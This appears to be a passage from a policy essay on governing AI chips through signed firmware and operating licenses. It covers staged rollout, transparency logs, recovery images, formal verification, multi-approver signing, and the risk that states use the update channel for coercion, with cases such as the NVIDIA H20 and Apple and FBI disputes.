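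The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million machines, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. Many machines crashed again each time they restarted, so staff had to delete the file by hand, often after looking up a disk-encryption key. About 99 percent of the Windows machines running Falcon were back online by July 29.

CrowdStrike let customers delay new versions of its Falcon program, but it sent data files to everyone at once. Staged rollout would have helped most. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1 percent of the roughly 8.5 million affected machines first and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed. A governance ruleset sent to every chip at once as signed data would carry the same risk.

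### Public logs of every release

A transparency log is a public list of releases that anyone can read and that nobody can secretly edit. Web browsers already rely on such logs to expose false website certificates. For chips, a log could work like this:

1. Before publishing a release, the manufacturer sends its hash to the log.
2. The log's operator adds the hash to a tree like the one in an LMS key, where a single top hash depends on every entry, and signs the new top hash.
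3. Independent witnesses check that the new tree still contains every old entry, then sign the top hash too.
4. The release travels with the signed top hash and the neighboring hashes on its path through the tree. The chip recomputes the top hash and rejects the release if it doesn't match or if too few witnesses have signed.

In a log of 1,000 releases, the proof is only 10 neighboring hashes, or 480 bytes with SHA-384, plus the signatures. It travels with the file, so it also works on an isolated network. The witnesses stop an operator from showing one owner a tree with a special release and everyone else a tree without it.

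A log would make it hard to use a special release to spy on one company. Petrie and Aarne noted that an approver can't easily prove it has not secretly signed some other update. If chips accept only logged releases, a secret signature is useless, so the approver has less to prove. Apple uses a similar rule for its Private Cloud Compute servers. An iPhone sends them data only if they attest to running software that is listed in a public log.

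The log lists releases whether or not they are malicious. It would have included the malicious Orion updates, so someone still has to rebuild and examine each release. Publishing an urgent fix also shows attackers where the vulnerability is before every chip has been updated. One compromise is to log the hash immediately, give the file to auditors, and publish the source a few weeks later. During those weeks, owners would be running code that only the approvers and auditors had studied.

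### Staged rollout

With staged rollout, signers release an update to a small group of chips, wait, and continue only if those chips keep working. If a fault affects one chip in 1,000, a random sample of about 3,000 chips has a 95 percent chance of including at least one failure. Detecting a fault that appears only on one type of server requires a sample that includes that type. Staged rollout can also miss malicious code that stays dormant at first, as the Orion backdoor did.

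Releasing updates in stages conflicts with the demand that rules bind everyone at once. Rival states would object if their chips had to obey a new limit a month before anyone else's. The signers could release the code in stages and start the rule everywhere on one fixed date, but starting the rule would then change every chip simultaneously. To test that change first, a small pilot group should get an earlier date, with each state contributing an equal share of chips.

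The old firmware may be about to expire when the pilot fails. In Aarne and Petrie's scheme, a majority of the approvers could extend its lifetime, so halting a faulty rollout would not disable anyone's chips.

Security repairs are harder to release in stages because attackers can study the repair to find the flaw in chips that haven't received it yet. The better AI gets at this, the less time signers can safely wait. A reasonable policy might allow weeks for a new rule but only hours for a repair to a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, accepting a higher risk that the repair is faulty.

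### Recovery images

SP 800-193, the firmware resilience guidelines published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2018, recommends that device makers protect firmware from unauthorized changes, detect corruption, and restore a working version. A device can restore its firmware from a recovery image, a trusted copy that the running firmware cannot overwrite. If the startup check finds that the main copy is damaged, a separate recovery mechanism replaces it with the recovery image.

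Eclypsium recommends SP 800-193 for all AI hardware, including GPUs, and warns that GPU firmware often lacks signature checks or rollback protection. The company sells firmware security products and doesn't say which GPUs it means. NVIDIA's documentation shows that its data-center GPUs have both protections.

Recovery conflicts with rollback protection because a recovery image made at the factory has a low security version number. If the chip accepts it anyway, an owner could deliberately damage the main firmware to get the old rules back, but if the chip refuses it, recovery fails. The recovery image could instead be a minimal program that can only attest to its own state and install a current signed release. It would keep the main computing cores off, so it would need no rules for AI workloads. An owner would then gain nothing by triggering it, although an isolated site might wait days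 for someone to deliver a good release.

A damaged file is easier to detect than a faulty one. A corruption check would have passed CrowdStrike's faulty file because it was exactly what the company had meant to send. So a chip also needs to count failed starts and enter recovery after, say, three in a row.

### Keeping rules separate from code

Many policy changes need only new numbers. If the ruleset is a short data file in a fixed format, its signers can change a limit but can't add a function that copies the owner's data. This makes a stolen ruleset key less dangerous than a stolen firmware key.

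A valid data file can still disable chips, for example by setting the permitted amount of computation to zero, so the code should enforce a lower bound on each limit as well as an upper one. But a lower bound also prevents approvers from using a data file to halt all training in an emergency. They would need either the larger number of signatures required for a code change or a separate emergency power, which an attacker might capture.

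The ruleset format should stay simple. A ruleset that can express complicated conditions needs a complicated interpreter, and a flaw in that interpreter could let a data file do things that the system's designers meant to reserve for code.

### Proving the installer correct

Formal verification means writing a mathematical proof that a program meets a stated specification for every input the proof covers. A separate program, the proof checker, then confirms each step. The specification for an installer might include these properties:

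- It never accepts a release without valid signatures from k different approvers.
- It never lowers the minimum security version number.
- A power cut at any moment leaves at least one release that can start.
- No file, however malformed, can make it read or write outside the memory meant for it.

Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 test programs built from those libraries, for inputs under 64 MB on a modeled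 RISC-V processor running Linux. Within those limits, the programs always exit without a crash or a memory error.

This is the kind of error that crashed Windows in 2024. The control processors in NVIDIA's GPUs also use RISC-V, and Petrie and Aarne report that the processors' security logic already appears to be formally verified. The firmware doesn't run on Linux, so engineers would have to model the chip's own hardware instead. Claude's proofs are about compiled code, so they don't depend on the compiler working correctly. Similar proofs about the firmware would reduce the danger from a corrupted compiler that every approver uses.

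Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it matters little if an AI system sometimes writes nonsense, because a small, verified checker will reject any invalid proof and make the system try again. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* suggests that security may come to depend on proving vulnerabilities absent instead of patching them quickly. Galois works in formal verification, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but such a proof is a plausible goal for an installer of a few thousand lines.

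A proof shows only that software meets its specification, so it can miss flaws that the specification doesn't rule out. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, warn that now that proofs take less effort, the bottleneck is deciding what to prove and how to model the system. The Update Framework's software once let a single key meet a signature threshold by signing several times. The flaw didn't make the code crash, so a proof of memory safety would have missed it. The first property in the list above would have exposed it, but only because that property includes the word "different". Proofs about software also assume that the processor carries out each instruction correctly, which an owner with laboratory equipment may be able to prevent.

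Proofs could also help approvers who must sign an urgent repair before they have time to read it. If the manufacturer supplied a proof with each release, every government could run its own checker on the file and confirm within hours that the installer still had the agreed properties. People would still need to review other parts of the firmware for flaws, as well as any repair that required a change to the specification.

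## The update channel as a tool of coercion

Reproducible builds, public logs and proofs help approvers avoid signing a harmful file by mistake, but they do not protect a chip's owner from approvers who knowingly sign one, or refuse to sign an update, because they want something in return.

Coercion here means that a party entitled to sign updates or licenses threatens to impose or withhold one to extract something unrelated to the agreed rules. For example, a government might refuse to renew the operating licenses of another country's chips until that country dropped a tariff. Enforcement uses the same power to make owners follow the rules, as when a regulator refuses a license after a failed audit. If someone steals a key and disables chips for ransom, that is an attack rather than coercion, because the thief has no right to sign.

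Some cases are harder to classify:

| Case | Is it coercion? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A state stops a rival's chips on the first day of a war and demands nothing | No | It is sabotage by a lawful signer, with no demand to meet |
| A government refuses licenses to a company because of sanctions over a war | Usually | The rules for AI chips don't concern the war, unless buyers accepted a sanctions clause |
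| An approver blocks a security repair until the others accept a stricter safety limit | Not quite | The demand goes beyond the agreed rules but is about the same subject |
| A state that is behind in AI withholds its signature until the leader shares its technology | It depends on the treaty | A treaty could make sharing one of the agreed rules |

The approver is using its veto properly if it blocked the repair because it thinks the file itself is unsafe. But if it would sign the same file in exchange for a new limit, it is bargaining with other countries' security, even if the limit is a good idea.

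Motives are also hard to prove. An owner sees only that no license has arrived, and a government that withholds it over a trade dispute can blame a security review. A country whose banks and hospitals run on foreign-licensed chips may soften its policies before anyone makes a threat or a demand.

### Where the leverage comes from

The argument that updates create coercive power runs as follows:

1. One state, or a company that takes its orders, controls signatures that chips need to keep working.
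2. Another country depends on those chips.
3. That country cannot replace them quickly.
4. The first state can therefore demand concessions from the second.

Ansari expects many states to reject remote disablement because it creates "a single point of geopolitical leverage". He contrasts it with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities with the host governments' consent but cannot switch them off.

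The update channel gives its controller leverage over chip owners only if firmware or licenses expire. Today, an H100 owner who ignores every future NVIDIA release loses security fixes but can still use the chip. The leverage comes from the same expiry dates that make new rules binding. States could share control of the signatures, but Ansari notes that proposals to spread the power to disable chips across several jurisdictions are still concepts without detailed designs. Sharing would achieve little if one state could order the manufacturer to sign firmware that bypassed the other states' control.

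A government worried about coercion can limit its dependence by refusing to buy the chips or by keeping essential services on chips that don't require a license. But dependence tends to grow after the purchase, as companies build services on the chips they have.

The third premise is strong in the short run but weaker over time. In 2023, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel made the most advanced logic chips. China is investing heavily to stop depending on foreign manufacturing, and Ansari cites assessments of its progress that range from "generations behind" to near parity with recent Western designs. He also cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which overly strict export controls backfire by speeding up the rival's own chip industry. An open threat to switch off chips could have the same effect, so a state might be able to use this leverage only once. Still, a license might expire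 within weeks, and the rival would need years to build a factory that could make replacement chips.

Even real leverage may not produce concessions. A state that makes such threats loses sales and trust, and its target may retaliate. The United States can already pressure other countries by restricting exports of new chips. Expiring licenses would extend that power to chips it has already sold, so a country could lose its existing data centers as well as its future ones.

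### Signers under government pressure

#### NVIDIA and the H20, 2025

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in the H20, a data-center chip for the Chinese market. The H20 is less advanced than the chips that US rules keep out of China. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's statement, which cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking features and said unnamed American experts had revealed that NVIDIA's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The statement gave no technical evidence of a backdoor. NVIDIA had to explain the risks and submit supporting documents. According to Xinhua's official account, in China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the purpose was to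 protect Chinese users' network and data security.

NVIDIA replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a means of remote access or control. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., then published a longer answer, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reported on August 6. The company denied that its chips had kill switches and opposed any law requiring them. It argued that a kill switch would be a single point of failure and would help hackers, and compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It defended software for monitoring and patching, provided that users know about it and consent.

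The denial covers the chips as NVIDIA sold them. But NVIDIA also signs their firmware, so it could add a remote shutdown in a later release if the US government ordered it to. Its 2025 statements could not rule that out. The remaining safeguard is that the owner must agree to install the release, and expiring firmware and operating licenses are meant to remove it. NVIDIA's standard of consent would therefore exclude most proposals for enforced updates, including fully public ones. Its objection to single points of failure is weaker against a scheme with several approvers, and it also applies to NVIDIA's own signing key.

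Chinese authorities soon discouraged companies from using the H20, most strongly for government or national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Security may not have been the only reason, because Geopolitechs notes that skepticism about the chip had risen in China after US officials called it outdated and said selling it could hold back Huawei. Still, a supplier can lose business over a suspected off-switch even if no one has shown that it exists.

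The Chip Security Act, the US bill on tracking exported chips, now has a clause that addresses this suspicion. CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes the clause on its page *The Chip Security Act*. Under the clause, nobody may construe the act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The group describes this as an explicit ban, but the quoted words only establish that the act does not require a kill switch. NVIDIA could still add one, and another law could still require it.

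Representative Foster's account of NVIDIA's private assurances, as relayed by Newsroom America, gives some support to the Chinese regulator's claim about tracking but none to its claim about remote shutdown.

In November 2026, the US Commerce Department began requiring licenses to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026), the aim was to stop Chinese developers from getting around export controls by using data centers abroad. An export rule does not switch off chips already in those countries. If those chips had needed US operating licenses, Washington could have applied its new policy to them too, imposing a condition that did not exist when their owners bought them.

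People at a company that signs firmware updates can come under pressure from foreign governments as well as their own.

#### Apple and the FBI, 2016

HotHardware's *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches* compared NVIDIA's reply to Apple's stand against the FBI nine years earlier. In December 2015, two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered one attacker's work iPhone but could not unlock it, and feared that the phone would erase its data after ten wrong passcodes.

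On February 16, 2016, a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone by supplying signed software that would run only on that phone. The software was to disable the phone's erase function, remove the delays between passcode guesses and let the FBI enter passcodes electronically.

The FBI needed Apple to sign the software as well as write it, because an iPhone runs only system software that Apple has signed. In March, government lawyers wrote in a footnote that Apple could instead hand over its source code and signing key if it preferred.

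Apple refused. It told the court that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks and that many similar demands would follow. It also argued that the All Writs Act of 1789, on which the order relied, did not give the court this power, and that forcing a company to write and sign code violated its freedom of speech. The day before the hearing, the government asked for a delay. A week later, it announced that it had opened the phone with outside help, and it dropped its demand. The case therefore never settled whether a US court can compel a company to sign software.

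The attacker's employer, San Bernardino County, owned the phone and had agreed to the search, so the owner was not being coerced. The dispute is relevant because the government tried to use a signer's power through an ordinary court order, without stealing a key. Apple could fight the order in public. Had the order been secret, Apple's customers could not have known whether it had complied. Requiring a second signature from an approver abroad would protect AI chips better, because one government's order to one company would no longer be enough to get an update signed.

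#### Microsoft and Nayara Energy, 2025

Nayara Energy, which runs an oil refinery at Vadinar in India, has about 8 percent of the country's refining capacity, according to S&P Global. On July 18, 2025, the European Union included Nayara in its sanctions against Russia, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13 percent of it (WorldECR, 2025). Microsoft then suspended its services to Nayara. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) reported that employees could not reach their email or the data they needed for daily operations. In a statement quoted in The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025), Nayara complained that it had fully paid for the licenses.

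Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, which issued a notice to Microsoft on July 28. Microsoft restored the services on July 30, before the hearing. Nayara said the court had decided in its favor (Rediff, 2025), but *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* (Thyagarajan) reports that Nayara withdrew the case. The court recorded that the immediate problem was over and let Nayara return if the problem recurred, so it did not decide whether Microsoft had the right to cut off a paying customer.

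Microsoft is a US company, but the pressure on it came from the EU. Nayara blamed Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions. If Nayara was right, a signer may cut off a customer out of caution, without a direct order. The court could summon Microsoft's Indian subsidiary, which probably helped Nayara. The court would have had far less power over a foreign government that was refusing to sign licenses.

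The dispute lasted at most 12 days, from the sanctions to the return of service. If Nayara had instead owned AI chips with licenses that came up for renewal at evenly spread times, 12 days without renewals would have stopped all of the chips under 7-day licenses, about 40 percent under 30-day licenses, and about 13 percent under 90-day licenses. Long licenses give an owner time to reach a court, but they also let old rules stay in force for longer.

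### Extending old firmware when approvers disagree

In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, all the chips lock down if the approvers cannot agree on new firmware in time, so any approver could demand concessions in exchange for its signature. The danger is greatest if one state has secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips. It could then disable everyone else's chips by refusing to sign, while its own kept running. Aarne and Petrie propose several ways to limit this leverage.

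Their remedy is to let a smaller number of approvers extend the lifetime of the current firmware. Suppose there are three approvers, A, B and C:

| Signatures needed for an extension | Who could secretly keep the old rules | Who could block an extension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any one approver | Only all three together |
| 2 | Any two together | Any two together |
| 3 | Nobody | Any one approver |

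If one signature is enough, no approver can coerce the others by withholding theirs, but a single approver can cheat. Suppose release 7 expires on March 1, and all three approvers sign release 8, which bans a certain type of training. One of them then secretly signs a second file that extends release 7 until June 1 and loads it onto chips in a closed data center. Rollback protection does not prevent this because those chips have never run release 8.

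If an extension needs two signatures, A cannot do this alone. But A and B together can refuse to extend the firmware until C gives them what they want. Their own chips would stop too, so the threat would also hurt them, unless they signed an extension and hid it from C. An ordinary extension works on every chip, so C could keep its chips running with one leaked copy. A and B could avoid that risk if the format let them limit an extension to particular chips, so the format should only allow extensions that work on every chip.

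Attestation would expose an approver that was still running release 7, except on chips it had falsely reported lost. Aarne and Petrie's signing device, which numbers everything an approver signs, could close that gap. In the example, it would work like this:

1. A's signing device approves release 8, records it as item 21, and notes that it replaces release 7 on March 1.
2. A asks the device to extend release 7 until June 1.
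3. The device finds that the extension conflicts with item 21 and refuses to sign.

The design is unfinished, and some of the open questions are difficult. A could request the extension before the device had any record of release 8. The other approvers would then have to inspect the device's full record before relying on A's signature. A also has physical possession of the device and may have a laboratory that can open it. Backups are also a problem, because two devices with the same key but separate records could each sign one of the conflicting files. Finally, if release 8 turned out to be faulty, the approvers would have a good reason to extend release 7, which the device is built to prevent.

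A public log of releases could also cover extensions. If chips accepted only extensions that appeared in the log, A could still sign one alone, but B and C would see it and could respond. This would not require trusting A's device, but it would depend on witnesses not helping A hide the entry.

### Licenses from any one of several states

Aarne and Petrie suggest letting any one of several major states sign a chip's operating license, so that the chip stops only if all of them refuse. If the United States and the European Union were both among those states, the United States could not shut down a Brazilian data center as long as the European Union was willing to sign.

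The drawback is that each of these states could also protect its own companies and allies from enforcement. The licenses would work mainly against groups that all of these states wanted to stop, such as terrorists. A country outside the set would still need help from at least one member, which might want a favor in return, but the country could at least choose which member to ask.

Any-one licensing also makes it harder to be sure that a missing chip has stopped working. Petrie and colleagues point out that a license is itself proof that it was issued, but that proving nobody has issued one is more difficult. With five possible issuers, all five would have to prove that they had not issued a license.

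Location checks create similar leverage, because whoever runs the reference servers can disable a chip by ignoring its requests. Petrie and colleagues suggest letting chips use servers run by several states and hiding each chip's identity from the operators, so that no operator can single out one owner. An operator could still refuse to answer any chip that did not identify itself.

### A guaranteed baseline

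A baseline ruleset limits what signers can take away. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights, since some computing would remain available however long the signers withheld approval. Petrie and colleagues describe two permitted uses. Chips in a small cluster with a slow connection to the outside could run anything. Larger clusters could run specific workloads that an authority had permanently approved, such as a particular AI model with particular safeguards.

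If approvers signed most popular models in this way, many chips that only run finished models would need no operating license. Developers would still need licenses for research and training, so a refusal would slow a country's AI companies but would not shut down AI services in its hospitals. A baseline this generous could also replace lifetime extensions and make majority voting easier to accept, because a state that disliked a new rule could fall back on the baseline. However, Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept losing frontier research indefinitely.

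The guarantee protects against the signers only if they cannot change the baseline with a forced update, since they could use one to shrink it. But this also means that nobody can repair the baseline without the owner's consent. An owner who found a loophole in it could deliberately let the main firmware expire and use the loophole for the rest of the chip's life.

A baseline can become too permissive even without a bug. Its limit on outside connections is meant to keep small clusters from joining into a large one, but researchers keep finding ways to train models over slower links. A permanently approved model might also turn out to be more dangerous than anyone knew when it was approved. Petrie and colleagues add that a state with the power to approve its own workloads could undermine the international rules. Early versions of a baseline should probably allow too little, since owners would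 gladly install an update that allowed more.

### Limits on future rules

A ratchet allows rules to become looser but never stricter, and voluntary updates have the same effect. Either would prevent anyone from imposing a new restriction, such as a duty to report to a foreign government, but it would also block mandatory repairs and any enforcement mechanism that later proved necessary.

With a ratchet, an approver can no longer threaten to impose an update but can still threaten to withhold one. If chips start with very strict rules and need updates to do more, an approver can demand concessions before approving each update. A ratchet therefore protects owners best when the original rules already allow most of what they need.

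Davidad's permanent limits on future rules could cover more than a ratchet does, but Aarne and Petrie explain why the most useful ones are hard to write. States would want a guarantee that no future ruleset will favor or harm a particular state, but a chip cannot check a ruleset for fairness. It could reject a ruleset that named a country, but not one that slowed down every chip with a certain memory size when only one country used such chips. Simple numerical limits are more practical, such as rejecting any ruleset that sets the training limit below a fixed floor.

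### Disclosing the power to disable

Davidad also requires that any power to disable chips be public. In his specification, governments can block certain computations even when a determined owner tries to run them, but only under policies they have disclosed. He rules out a "secret lever" that would let an authority shut down someone's AI service. The policies may contain confidential data, such as the questions in a safety test. Someone could abuse this exception by designing a hidden test that one company's models would fail.

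Disclosure lets buyers judge the risk before they pay. It would also have answered part of the Chinese regulator's complaint about the H20, if Chinese experts could have checked that the published policies were complete. But disclosure does not limit how a government uses a power it has disclosed. Even if a published policy states that a chip stops working without a monthly license from the US government, the government can still refuse the license for any reason.

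A public log can't show that a license was refused, because a refusal produces no file to record. The agreement behind the chips would have to require signers to publish each refusal with a reason and allow an appeal, preferably while the old license was still valid. A chip cannot enforce these legal safeguards.

### The case for keeping a veto

Some people would not want to remove this leverage. Aarne and Petrie present the view that frontier AI development could affect everyone, and might threaten human survival, so it should go ahead only with the consent of all major parties. On this view, it is good that a single approver can stop development by refusing to sign. A group of approvers could also use its leverage to insist on more safety or a fairer distribution of benefits.

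Aarne and Petrie consider an arrangement in which each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI computing through operating licenses. They would not expect anyone to use this power regularly, but it would give states that had fallen behind a way to make the leaders slow down or share their technology. They call it a less explosive variant of a proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in which states threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects to deter any of them from racing ahead. A veto that covered only new kinds of training runs would be more precise but harder to build.

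A veto is much easier to justify for research chips than for chips that run essential services, and Aarne and Petrie say it would be particularly feasible if designers could separate the two. Even then, a state can use a veto meant for safety to win a trade dispute. The state with the least frontier research loses the least by blocking everyone, so it can demand the most in return for its consent. A treaty could list the acceptable grounds for a veto, but a veto would stop the chips regardless of the real reason for it.

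States that found this unacceptable could agree to verification alone. Their chips would report on how owners used them but would not enforce rules, so a rival could not stop the chips by withholding a signature. Aarne and Petrie think such an agreement would probably be more stable than binding rules, because each side could respond at once if it caught the other cheating. But both sides would have large numbers of unrestricted chips ready for a sudden race.

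Petrie and colleagues describe a compromise in which owners bind their own chips. A state could commit its chips to a ruleset for, say, one year, with no way to cancel early, and the chips could prove to a rival that the commitment was in force. Each side would promise to renew well before the year ended, so a missed renewal would give the other side a warning. Someone would still have to sign firmware repairs, but no outside authority would write the rules or issue licenses. Neither state would want to commit first, so they could take turns, each binding a small share of its chips at a time.
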